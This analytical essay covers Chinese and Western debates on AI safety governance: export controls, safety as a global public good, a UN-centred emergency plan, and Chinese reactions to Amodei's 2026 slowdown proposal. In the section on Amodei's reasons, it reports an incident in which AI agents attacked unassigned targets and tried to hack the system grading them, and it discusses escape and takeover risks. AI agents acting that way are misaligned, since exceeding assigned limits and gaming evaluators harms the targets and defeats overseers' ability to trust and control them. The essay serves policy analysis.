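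Dong writes that people now construct a story about risk first and work out the technical threats afterward. That may describe policy papers well, but it is less true of experiments. Western researchers may have helped make self-replication a popular subject, but they couldn't determine how models would behave in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's copying tests. Dong accepts that acknowledging that risk is constructed "doesn't mean denying reality".

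### Whether export controls are a safety measure

In September 2025, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab published "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", an essay aimed mainly at American researchers. An American who works on export controls summarized and answered it in Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*.

Qian objected that Americans who mix up the two subjects damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. She described researchers who told Chinese acquaintances about their work on export controls, or assumed that they would approve of it. She asked why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research, and quoted a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", which means that people's position determines what they think. Her argument is also practical, because a country that feels under attack is less likely to take safety advice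 from the attacker.

The Silicon Ranch writer concedes much of this. American researchers often reason that the spread of powerful AI increases existential risk, that export controls slow the spread, and that everybody should therefore support the controls. The writer thinks this argument skips the question of who gets to keep the technology, which people may disagree about even if they agree that it is safer for fewer to have it. The controls also attract supporters who care mainly about opposing China or protecting American business.

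The writer nevertheless maintains that the controls reduce existential risk whatever their supporters' motives. The writer also argues that efforts to work with China on safety can continue alongside the controls, because different organizations handle each and because Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. The writer compares pursuing both to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while cooperating on reactor safety, a kind of comparison that Su and Jia reject.

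Qian and her critic are partly talking about different things, since a policy can be a safety measure because of its purpose or because of its effect. Judged by purpose, the chip controls look like a weak safety measure, because they depend mainly on the buyer's country and not on how carefully the buyer tests its models.

The effect of export controls is harder to judge. Chatham House expects that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, partly because of smuggling and poor enforcement. If so, they cause resentment and do little to make anyone safer. Even if they do slow China, the benefit depends on whether the United States uses the extra time well.

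American specialists argued about this again in May 2026, when Washington and Beijing were preparing talks on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told reporters that safety talks should accompany tighter controls, which would let the United States develop rules and then press China to adopt them. The consultant Paul Triolo, criticizing Anthropic's policy paper, wrote that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who calls the controls "an act of aggression", proposed loosening them in exchange for a safety agreement. All three accounts appear in Domino Theory. McGuire's plan openly treats an American lead as a way to set the rules, which gives Chinese skeptics plenty to quote.

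The Silicon Ranch writer also conceded that it was unclear why safety required limits on Chinese frontier models when existing models seemed well below a dangerous level. That judgment became harder to defend by mid-2026, when both governments were treating the hacking abilities of American models as a security problem. As a compromise, the writer proposed banning chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to computing power over the internet, with monitoring for dangerous uses. This would tie the restrictions more closely to what a company does, but it would also leave the monitoring to the side that owns the chips. The writer expected Chinese officials and companies to find the offer condescending.

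## The view that AI catastrophe is a common danger requiring global public goods

Chinese writers often accuse the United States of hoarding AI and, in the same article, describe the dangers of AI as shared by all countries. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025) of the Southwestern University of Finance and Economics do both in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's approach to global AI security governance and its strategic practice"). They write that American chip restrictions and technology alliances damage international security, and call for an "AI security community" in which countries share interests, rights and responsibilities.

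Their term adapts the "community with a shared future for mankind", the Chinese leadership's phrase for an international order based on common interests and dangers. The government applied the phrase to AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, where it said AI governance bears on the fate of all humanity.

Scholars who use this language usually make a factual claim, that AI's dangers cross borders and so no country can protect itself alone, and a political one, that no country should seek its own security by holding others back. The possibility of catastrophe supports the factual claim well, because a runaway AI system would threaten people everywhere. It supports the political claim much less, because a government could agree that everyone is in danger and conclude that fewer countries should have the technology, as some American supporters of export controls do.

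Catastrophe takes up little space in some of this writing. The risks Liu and Xu describe in detail are technical faults, unemployment, loss of personal autonomy and crime. They mention loss of control only when listing documents they count as Chinese contributions to AI safety. Zhang Dongdong (2024), a lecturer at Dalian Maritime University, writes in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("The three global initiatives and a new approach to global AI governance") that the world suffers from "deficits" of development, security and civilization in governing AI. Zhang proposes to remedy these by carrying out three diplomatic initiatives of the Chinese government. Both papers come from schools of Marxism, the university departments that teach Party theory.

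Specialists in AI governance tend to discuss risk more explicitly. Cai (2025), in *Promoting the Construction of a New Paradigm for the Global Good Governance*, treats controllable risk as the premise of international cooperation and shared benefit as its aim. Yao Xu of Fudan, who wrote about human extinction in 2024, later led the center's report on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

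### Safety as a public good and AI as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and no one can stop others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as global examples. Ocean fish meet only the second condition, since each catch leaves fewer for others, and a satellite network meets only the first, since its owner can refuse customers. The paper's 16 co-authors include Jia Kai, the Shanghai scholar who criticized the nuclear analogy, and Zhao Jing of Tsinghua, though the co-authors don't necessarily agree with every point.

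Protection from an AI catastrophe meets both conditions. If engineers stop a dangerous system from escaping, people in Peru are safer whether or not Peru paid for the work, and their safety doesn't make people in Portugal any less safe. Companies and governments are therefore likely to spend too little on it. A company that delays a model for three months of testing, for example, bears the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit.

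Chinese leaders usually use the term differently, to describe AI as a means of providing things such as health care or climate forecasts. Liu and Xu quote Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI can be "an international public good that benefits humanity". According to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*, Premier Li Qiang (not the military-law scholar of the same name) made the same point at the conference that July and promised support for developing countries. An opinion piece from the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) recommends that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese government has proposed, start with "non-controversial public goods" such as climate modeling, disaster response and better farming.

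Most AI systems are not public goods in the economists' sense, because a provider can cut off a customer and a chip running one country's weather forecast can't run another's at the same time. An official who calls AI a public good is therefore promising access.

Liu and Xu mix the two uses in their list of "AI safety public goods" from China. The revised AI Safety Governance Framework belongs on the list because any government can read and copy it. So does the Shanghai statement on loss of control, though it is only partly Chinese, since Chinese and Western scientists wrote it together. But the list also includes a supercomputer in Zimbabwe, which is useful aid but has limited capacity, and a Chinese company's AI-based security service in Southeast Asia. Zhang Dongdong uses the term in a third way, calling the three diplomatic initiatives themselves international public goods.

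The confusion matters because providing one good can damage the other. Making a model open-weight is the surest way to give everyone access to it. That is probably harmless for a model that forecasts floods, but it could be disastrous for one that helps design a virus. Sharing safety research carries a similar but smaller risk. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI easier to understand or control may also make it more powerful. Governments could more safely share test procedures, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, which reveal less about how to build a stronger system.

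### Protection that adds up and protection set by the weakest member

Public goods also differ in how each country's effort contributes to the result. Suppose countries A, B and C put 9, 6 and 1 units of work a year into AI safety.

In the first case, each unit produces one new safety test that all three can use, which gives them 16 tests. If C stops contributing, everybody still has 15, so C has little reason to continue. B may notice this and cut back too.

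The second case concerns theft. Each of the three countries has a laboratory with a copy of the same dangerous model, and criminals who steal any copy can use it against all three. They will choose the laboratory with the weakest security. If the countries put their work into guarding the laboratories, everyone's protection is therefore 1, however well A guards its own copy.

Now suppose that A can afford three more units of work.

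| How A uses three more units | A | B | C | Shared tests (total) | Protection from theft (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't use them | 9 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| At home | 12 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| In C | 9 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 4 |

Extra work by A on shared tests is equally useful wherever A does it. But extra work on protection from theft achieves nothing at home, while in C it quadruples everyone's protection, including A's. Helping a poorer country with its security is therefore as much self-interest as generosity. An unwelcome implication is that if C stays at 1 and A won't help, A could cut its own effort from 9 to 1 without making anyone less safe.

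Blomquist and colleagues describe both patterns, along with a third in which only the best effort counts. If one laboratory discovered and published a reliable way to control advanced AI, everyone could use it, even if all the other laboratories had failed. This pattern favors concentrating money and talent in a few places.

Unlike the theft in the earlier example, real dangers rarely depend on the weakest member alone. Suppose the yearly chances of a dangerous system escaping are independent, at 1% in A, 2% in B and 20% in C. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then about 22.4%. C, the weakest member, can still reduce this most, but A's precautions also help. Halving C's risk lowers the total to 12.7%, while eliminating A's lowers it only to 21.6%.

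This reasoning assumes that C has a frontier laboratory from which a dangerous new model could escape. If it doesn't, C's chance is zero and the total falls to about 3%, all of it from A and B. For loss of control during development, the weakest member that matters is therefore the most careless of the few countries able to build such systems. But for misuse, any country can be the weak point, because a criminal can download an open-weight model anywhere and order DNA from a country that doesn't screen orders. This makes a strong case for including every country in work on biological risks, where Xiao Xi of Jilin University, according to Concordia AI, wants UN-centered cooperation. The case is weaker for loss of control, even though that danger seems to fit the language of a shared future best.

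### The World Internet Conference plan

The most detailed plan of this kind is the report that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led for the World Internet Conference in November 2025. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing, and China Daily (2025) lists Alibaba, Tencent and a Chinese state cybersecurity center among its founders. The drafters warn that AI could disrupt energy supplies, transport and finance across borders, cause military miscalculation, and threaten human survival. They argue that a gap in one country's regulation could endanger the whole world. They call this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.

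They propose a UN-centered system with three main functions:

- **Evaluation.** Countries would build shared testing platforms, test the most capable models together at regular intervals, and recognize one another's results for high-risk uses.
- **Warning.** Developers would report new capabilities and safety incidents to an international monitoring network. Technical experts would discuss routine risks, specialized organizations would handle risks in their own fields, and the gravest would go to senior officials or national leaders.
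- **Emergency response.** When a catastrophic risk appeared, governments would act together to suspend dangerous research, restrict flows of money and technology, or halt the use of a model.

A new platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate this work. The proposal draws on existing arrangements, including climate science assessments, aviation standards, peer review of nuclear safety and the World Health Organization's emergency rules. It calls for international conventions that would create binding obligations over time, and for regular assessments that would damage the reputation of any country that withdrew from its commitments.

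Some foundations for evaluation and warning already exist. Caixin Global's *Humanity’s Fate Can’t Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a 40-member scientific panel, a global dialogue on AI governance and a fund to help countries build AI capacity. The panel could assess evidence even if governments disagreed about how to respond to it.

Emergency response is harder, and the drafters do not settle who would declare an emergency, how much evidence that would take, or what would follow if a government refused to stop a project. The World Health Organization, one of the bodies they use as a model, can declare an international health emergency but can't close a laboratory. A treaty could create stronger powers, but only over the countries that joined it. Each country would also need the power under its own law to halt a project, which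 Zhou Hui's proposed "safety valve" would give China's State Council.

The drafters also want to govern computing power, data and open-source algorithms to prevent misuse, while helping developing countries obtain them. Their aim of "controllable" sharing is sensible, but somebody would have to decide what to withhold and from whom. The drafters criticize American export controls, yet an international body making these decisions would sometimes have to refuse requests too.

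The list of contributors includes Hu Naying of CAICT, employees of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI company MiniMax, and Zhang Linghan, who favors small, targeted rules at home. It also includes people who only provided comments, so not everyone on it necessarily supports a UN power to halt research. Official interest may be limited. Concordia AI notes that official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, even though the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, organizes the event.

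### Why agreement about danger does not produce cooperation

Dong Ting, an associate research fellow at Tsinghua's security studies center, doubts that such a unified system is possible. Dong's September 2025 essay starts from a speech by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in Shanghai that July. Scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodded as Hinton warned that AI might threaten human survival, but their countries went on competing.

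Dong traces this to the contest over which AI risks count, and argues that it is possible because AI's dangers are so hard to measure. Scientists can measure the effects of nuclear weapons, such as blast and radiation, and indicators of climate change, but there is no comparable measure of AI's dangers that would persuade everyone.

The theory of public goods suggests a simpler explanation. Two governments could agree completely about the danger and still race, because each would prefer that the other bear the burden of caution. Blomquist and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off. Dong's explanation helps when governments can't tell which systems are dangerous. Qi Haotian of Peking University distinguishes between how high a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Loss of control may be a very high risk that is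 hard to identify. Governments can then sign a declaration about extinction and still disagree about whether a particular model should be released.

The remedy depends on the explanation. Joint testing should help if governments disagree about the danger, but if they agree and don't trust one another, they need ways to check that the other side has slowed down.

Dong considers consensus on one framework "neither achievable nor necessary" and proposes "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules and learn from the results. Policymakers would still advance their own agendas in negotiations, but they would try to understand the concerns behind other countries' positions.

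This would work well for dangers mostly confined to one country. If Brazil and Japan regulate AI in hiring differently, each can copy what works, and a bad rule in one does little harm in the other. It would work badly where everyone's protection depends on the country with the weakest safeguards, because one country's failed experiment could harm everyone. The reasonable compromise is to leave most rules to national experiments and agree on a few common limits for systems that could cause a global catastrophe. Dong's call for "robust contingency mechanisms" is compatible with that, although the essay doesn't propose common limits.

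### Whether the shared-future language adds duties

Accepting Liu and Xu's proposal would require the Chinese government to change very little, which suggests that the proposal adds little to official diplomacy. They organize their argument around common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security, the same four adjectives, in the same order, as in the government's 2023 initiative. They ask developed countries to give developing ones more technical help, and mostly praise China for what it already does. Zhang Dongdong presents the Chinese approach as superior to Western ideas of putting one's own development first, seeking absolute security and expecting civilizations to clash. Neither paper is good evidence that Liu, Xu or Zhang fears an AI catastrophe.

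The World Internet Conference drafters would go further by requiring companies to disclose risks and accept audits, governments to submit to regular reviews, and leading developers to take responsibility for assessing frontier models. These duties would apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones, and the Chinese government would give up some freedom of action by accepting them. However, the wording is cautious, and obligations would become binding only at the end of a gradual process.

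The drafters' principle of differentiated responsibility comes from climate diplomacy, where richer countries accept heavier duties because they have done more to cause the problem and can better afford to fix it. Liu and Xu also adopt the principle, and describe China as the world's largest developing country. Yet China is one of the few countries that can build frontier AI. The drafters would divide duties according to development level, technological capacity and existing governance. China would have some of the heaviest duties if technological capacity decided the matter, but its diplomats could cite its development level to ask for lighter ones. The principle won't settle China's duties, the most important case, unless someone specifies which criterion counts for frontier models.

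Blomquist and colleagues raise the related worry that calling safety everyone's responsibility may weaken pressure on the few companies and states that create most of the risk. Countries that have never trained a large model have little influence over those developed in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

Official language can still be useful to people who want stronger rules. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh put a proposal to halt dangerous research into a report whose stated principles include "a shared future for humankind." They published it through an organization close to China's AI regulator. Concordia AI thinks the report could influence that regulator, and a proposal in less familiar terms might not have had the same chance.

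### A voice for the Global South, and the need for speed

The Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, has had little part in making rules for AI. The World Internet Conference drafters cite UN figures showing that only 7 of 193 member states joined all seven major governance initiatives of recent years, while 118 joined none. They add that Africa has less than 1% of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Relative to income, AI chips often cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich countries.

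These countries would suffer from an AI catastrophe that they had done almost nothing to cause, which is a strong reason to consult them. They may also have different priorities. Blomquist and colleagues compare them to developing countries in climate talks, which feared that limits on emissions would keep them poor. Their governments may see strict AI safety rules the same way, and a promise that safe AI will one day make everyone rich is unlikely to persuade them. They have more reason to comply if the rules come with help to build their own AI services.

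Consulting everyone takes time, and the drafters themselves point out that international negotiations usually last years, while AI changes by the month or even the week. Researchers at the security think tank CICIR have claimed that only China and the United States can lead, which would at least reduce the number of negotiators.

Giving the Global South a voice conflicts with acting quickly mainly if the same body has to set the rules and apply them. All UN members could spend several years agreeing on what counts as an emergency and who may declare one, then have a small committee apply those rules within hours. The World Health Organization's emergency committees, which the drafters cite, work in a similar way. Governments can also begin without waiting for the UN. Blomquist and colleagues note that nuclear safety rules developed mainly within countries, partly in response to accidents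 such as Three Mile Island, before contributing to international standards.

Developing countries would still have a practical interest in how the committee used its power. If it ordered a company to shut down a widely used model, a hospital in Nairobi that relied on the model to read X-rays could lose the service overnight. Kenya's government would want a say beforehand in what warning users get and who pays for a replacement.

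## Whether frontier AI development should be slowed or stopped

Emergency powers would stop dangerous projects one at a time, but some people want to slow all frontier AI development before an emergency happens. Three Western appeals have brought this idea to Chinese experts: the pause letter of March 2023, the superintelligence statement of October 2025, and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on September 12, 2026.

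Chinese computer scientists signed the first two appeals. The Chinese press reacted to the third with hostility, but most critics attacked Amodei's motives or his terms for China, and hardly any denied that advanced AI is dangerous.

### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

By signing the pause letter, the computer scientist Zeng Yi accepted both its warning and its remedy of a six-month halt.

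A Chinese scholar could have ignored the letter without dismissing the danger. Amodei himself thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Two more computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, signed the 2025 statement, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence until two conditions are met. The duty Zeng assigned to states in People's Daily three months later is milder, because it does not rule out developing superintelligence under rules.

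Neither appeal singled out China. The 2023 letter would even have helped companies that were behind, since they could have kept training until they matched GPT-4. A reader who suspected Americans of wanting to hold China back would have found little to object to in either text.

The evidence about these two appeals also differs from the evidence about Amodei's essay. Lists of signatories record only supporters, so they leave out any scholar who considered the 2023 letter an American trick. In September 2026, newspaper reporters sought out critics of the essay. This difference may explain part of the apparent change from support to hostility.

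### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, AI has been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

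His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
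3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He did not propose to halt training, and he expected progress to go on seeming fast.

The terms for China were the most contentious. In *The Race to What?*, an American commentary on the essay, Bauschard (2026) explains that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei argued that those projects would run alignment risks that American companies were working to prevent. He thought that even if they avoided these risks, a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily.

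Amodei also asked Washington to tighten the restrictions on Chinese AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his demand that the United States "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling, remote access to data centers outside China, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). According to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026), he expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

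These demands are consistent from an American point of view, because slowing down uses up the American lead and the controls restore it. But Chinese laboratories would bear part of the burden of American caution, while what China would gain by cooperating remained vague.

Bauschard also finds Amodei's argument inconsistent. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that powerful AI will obey whichever state owns it. If his warning is right, neither a Chinese nor an American company would gain a military advantage from a model it had lost control of.

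Amodei (2026) kept to these terms in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and described his aim as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

### The Foreign Ministry and the Global Times editorial

The opinion piece *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. It quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI.

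Guo may not have been answering the call for a slowdown. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Guo was asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. Two days earlier in the same newspaper, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) had presented the remark as a response to the whole "slow down" narrative. The later account is more specific and therefore probably more reliable. In either case, Guo's published words do not deny the danger or rule out a slowdown that applies to everyone.

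An editorial in the Party-run Global Times was harsher. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of trying to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global AI governance. It also said that excluding China from AI innovation would increase "trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control".

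That last argument depends on loss of control being a real danger. The mention of trial and error suggests that exclusion might increase the danger because laboratories that don't share their failures will repeat one another's mistakes. The editors may have made this argument only because it was convenient, but they used the danger against Amodei when they could have dismissed it.

### Xin Qiang on locking in an advantage

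Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, made the most careful published criticism. He was speaking to Global Times reporter Chen (2026) for *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*.

Xin first argued that Americans fear China will catch up faster if the United States slows down or regulates more tightly. As a result, he said, they focus more on containing China and may neglect safety, governance and long-term risks. This criticism applies to President Trump at least as much as to Amodei. The day before, Trump had dismissed people who warn about AI as "very negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead. Xin was criticizing a reason for refusing to slow down, so quoting him as an opponent of slowing would be misleading.

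Xin's second point was that no country should use the rules on AI to "lock in existing technological advantages" or to hold others back, because this would fragment cooperation further. This condition for acceptable rules is ambiguous. Any joint slowdown would constrain China's development, and a joint halt would preserve the American lead, so a strict reading excludes even an equal pause. A looser reading excludes only rules that bind late starters more tightly than leaders. The looser reading fits better with his complaint that Washington neglects safety, but his published remarks don't make clear which he meant.

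### The other critics

Xin was one of 11 Chinese commentators whom the Global Times quoted by name in four reports between September 14 and 18.

| Commentator | Position | Main objection | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin Qiang | American studies scholar, Fudan | Rivalry pushes safety aside; rules must not lock in advantages | Terms of the remedy |
| Xiao Qian | AI governance scholar, Tsinghua | Anthropic wants protection from Chinese competitors | Messenger |
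| Liu Dian | Researcher, Fudan's China Institute | Tests and audits would slow competitors more than leaders | Remedy |
| Liang Huaixin | National security researcher, University of International Business and Economics | Talk of safety hides a desire to preserve American dominance | Messenger |
| Wang Peng | Researcher, Beijing Academy of Social Sciences | The dispute is about who writes the industry's rules | Messenger |
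| Li Yong | Trade researcher | Talk of runaway AI protects investors | Messenger, perhaps the danger |
| Zhou Mi | Trade researcher | Zero-sum thinking splits the global supply chain | Messenger |
| Xiang Ligang | Telecom analyst | Amodei wants cooperation and containment at once | Terms of the remedy |
| Ma Jihua | Telecom analyst | No company will really slow down | Messenger and feasibility |
| Zhang Xiaorong | Director of a technology research institute | Leaders want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers | Messenger and remedy |
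| Liu Shaoshan | Robotics researcher, Shenzhen | Companies profit from making AI seem dangerous | Messenger |

Five of the 11 are policy scholars. Five of the ten besides Xin are trade researchers or industry analysts, and their knowledge of markets doesn't make them authorities on whether AI might escape control.

Li comes closest to rejecting the danger, since he calls the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments have disappointed. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei, says that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to exaggerate how powerful and dangerous AI is. But according to People's Daily Online, he also warns that people should take long-term risks seriously.

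Two of the objections would matter even if Amodei were sincere. Liu Dian argues that established companies can afford audits that newcomers would struggle to pay for. That is plausible, though lighter rules for smaller companies could reduce the problem. Ma expects every company to want others to slow down "while they keep running". American experts described the same difficulty in July, saying that no company can credibly slow down alone because less cautious rivals would gain (Fortune, 2026). Ma concludes that the talk of slowing down is empty, whereas the American laboratories concluded that they needed the government to verify a slowdown and bind everyone at once.

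Global Times reporters looked for signs of bad faith in Anthropic's business. The essay appeared a day after news that the company planned to raise $100 billion on the stock market. Anthropic had also agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years and to make other large purchases of computing power. The timing is a fair reason for suspicion, but the spending is weaker evidence of bad faith because Amodei had asked for a coordinated slowdown and had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone.

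By late November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing legal speed limits on self-improving AI. These steps count against the idea that he was only marketing his company, but they don't address Xin's and Xiang's objections to how he would treat China.

All 11 comments come from one newspaper, which had already attacked the essay in an editorial. Its reporters chose whom to interview and which remarks to print. Xiao Qian has warned elsewhere about extreme misuse of AI, but the newspaper quoted her on Anthropic's fear of cheaper Chinese models. A scholar who liked part of Amodei's plan may have had little chance of being quoted.

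Distrust of Amodei extends beyond the newspaper. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his own skills within a year, but thought that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race," he wrote. He disliked the race but would dislike an Anthropic victory more, and wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone.

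Zhang adds that political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls to explain what American leaders do, and often miss how sincerely those leaders hold their beliefs. If she is right, further assurances of Amodei's good intentions will persuade few people in Beijing, though better terms might persuade more.

### Chinese scholars who would accept a halt

Some Chinese policy scholars had already supported stopping AI development under certain conditions. They include Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, in the 2024 *Science* article, and Zhou Hui, in his "safety valve" proposal. The World Internet Conference report also provides for a halt in an emergency.

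Under each proposal, the reason to stop is what a system can do or how dangerous it has become, regardless of its developer's nationality. Amodei's first step works the same way, but his limit on slowing depends on who is ahead. A scholar could therefore consistently agree with Xue and Gao and reject Amodei's plan. None of these proposals was a reply to him, so they don't show how their supporters judged his essay.

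Government policy gives Chinese scholars little encouragement to go further. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter essay from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee (2026) argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while Chinese officials mostly weigh political control against speed. Lee's main evidence is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen lists six kinds of AI risk, starting with threats to political security, and proposes stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but he does not suggest slowing down. The government also wants the use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

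Those targets are about spreading AI, however, and a pause at the frontier would not prevent a factory or hospital from installing existing models. If China gains more from using AI widely than from owning the best model, it might even lose less from a pause than the United States would. Lee doesn't make this argument, and she thinks people in China who worry about frontier risks have much less influence than the security and industrial ministries.

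### A pause as seen from eight months behind

Whether a country behind in AI should accept a pause depends on the terms. Brookings researchers put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. If the lead is exactly eight months and progress is measured in months of normal work, the leader starts at 8 and the follower at 0, and both usually advance by one point a month.

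The table shows where they stand after 18 months. Each pause lasts the first six months. Tighter chip controls begin immediately and cut the follower's speed by a quarter whenever it is working.

| Arrangement | Leader | Follower | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, no new controls | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Only the leader pauses | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Both pause | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Both pause, with tighter chip controls | 20 | 9 | 11 |
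| No pause, with tighter chip controls | 26 | 13.5 | 12.5 |

The follower most prefers a one-sided pause, because it closes most of the gap. Such a pause also does more for safety than one might expect, because when the leader resumes work after six months, the follower has reached only 6 and nobody has built anything more advanced than what existed at the start. Amodei's limit rests on this reasoning. The leader alone can keep the frontier from advancing for up to eight months, but after that the follower moves ahead and the frontier advances again.

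An eight-month slowdown may be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, the United States would need China's agreement, and China's view of the terms would matter a great deal.

A joint pause leaves the follower eight months behind, the same as no pause, so a follower that cared only about catching up would gain nothing by signing. It would have a reason to sign only if it also valued six months in which engineers could study existing models before anyone built stronger ones. Its decision therefore depends partly on how dangerous it thinks frontier AI is, even when the terms are equal.

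If chip controls will tighten whether or not the follower joins a six-month joint pause, it ends up 11 months behind by joining and 12.5 months behind by refusing, so it does slightly better to join. If refusing would preserve the present terms, it should refuse. Since Amodei wants the tighter controls in either case, this arithmetic suggests that China should accept a joint pause even on his terms. In practice, a government might refuse to avoid rewarding pressure, or because it expects its own chipmakers to replace the restricted chips.

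A growing gap could also make war more likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American interests if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Chinese leaders might prefer to act before the American advantage became permanent.

Each side also has to consider that the other might cheat on a joint pause. If the follower honors the pause while the leader secretly continues at half speed, the leader gains three months and the gap grows to 11 months, just as it does with tighter chip controls. If the leader honors the pause while the follower secretly continues at full speed, the gap falls to two months. For a follower that cares only about the gap, even a small chance that the leader will cheat makes signing worse than refusing.

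Checking public releases would not be enough to prevent this. *America First*, an American newsletter essay, points out that companies can slow the publication of new capabilities without slowing internal progress nearly as much. Inspectors would have to see what was running inside the laboratories. Amodei's embedded evaluators might do this, but his example is METR, an American nonprofit. Beijing would probably want to choose its own inspectors for laboratories in California, and Washington would expect to do the same in Hangzhou.

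The example also assumes that the follower advances independently. The same essay suggests, as speculation, that slowing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too. If a third of the follower's progress came from learning from the leader's newest models, a one-sided pause would let it advance by only four points in six months. The gap would then fall to four months instead of two, so the leader would lose less of its lead by pausing first.

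### An offer that would test the objection

It is unclear from the September reactions whether Amodei's critics oppose any slowdown in AI or only an unequal one. A specific offer could help clarify their position. Under it, the United States and China would both stop training models above the same measured level of ability for six months, and each would choose inspectors to visit the other's largest data centers. Washington would add no chip controls during that time, and the pause would end unless both governments renewed it.

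If critics accepted this offer, it would show that their objection was to unequal treatment. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a limit so low that both countries had to stop at once would still preserve the American lead. Xin might see that as locking in an advantage.

A second offer would avoid that problem by setting the limit at the level American laboratories have already reached. Chinese laboratories could keep working until they caught up, which would take eight months in the example, so the pause would need to last at least that long. Someone who rejected only the first offer would be objecting to the frozen gap. Anyone who rejected both would probably oppose slowing itself or foreign inspectors, and the organizers could find out which by asking about inspection separately.

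Other proposals resemble parts of this test. Lifland recommends that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. In the example, a two-month pause would cut the lead from eight months to six. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post by a signatory of the 2025 statement, proposes a negotiated limit on the electrical power of new data centers in both countries. Inspectors could probably check a power limit more easily than a limit on ability, since large data centers are hard to hide.

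But even the same power limit for both sides might seem unequal. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China. If that meant 10 units of computing power against 1, and each country could add one more, the ratio would fall from 10 to 5.5 while the difference stayed at nine units. American officials could call the smaller ratio a concession, and Chinese officials could say the unchanged difference locks in an American advantage.

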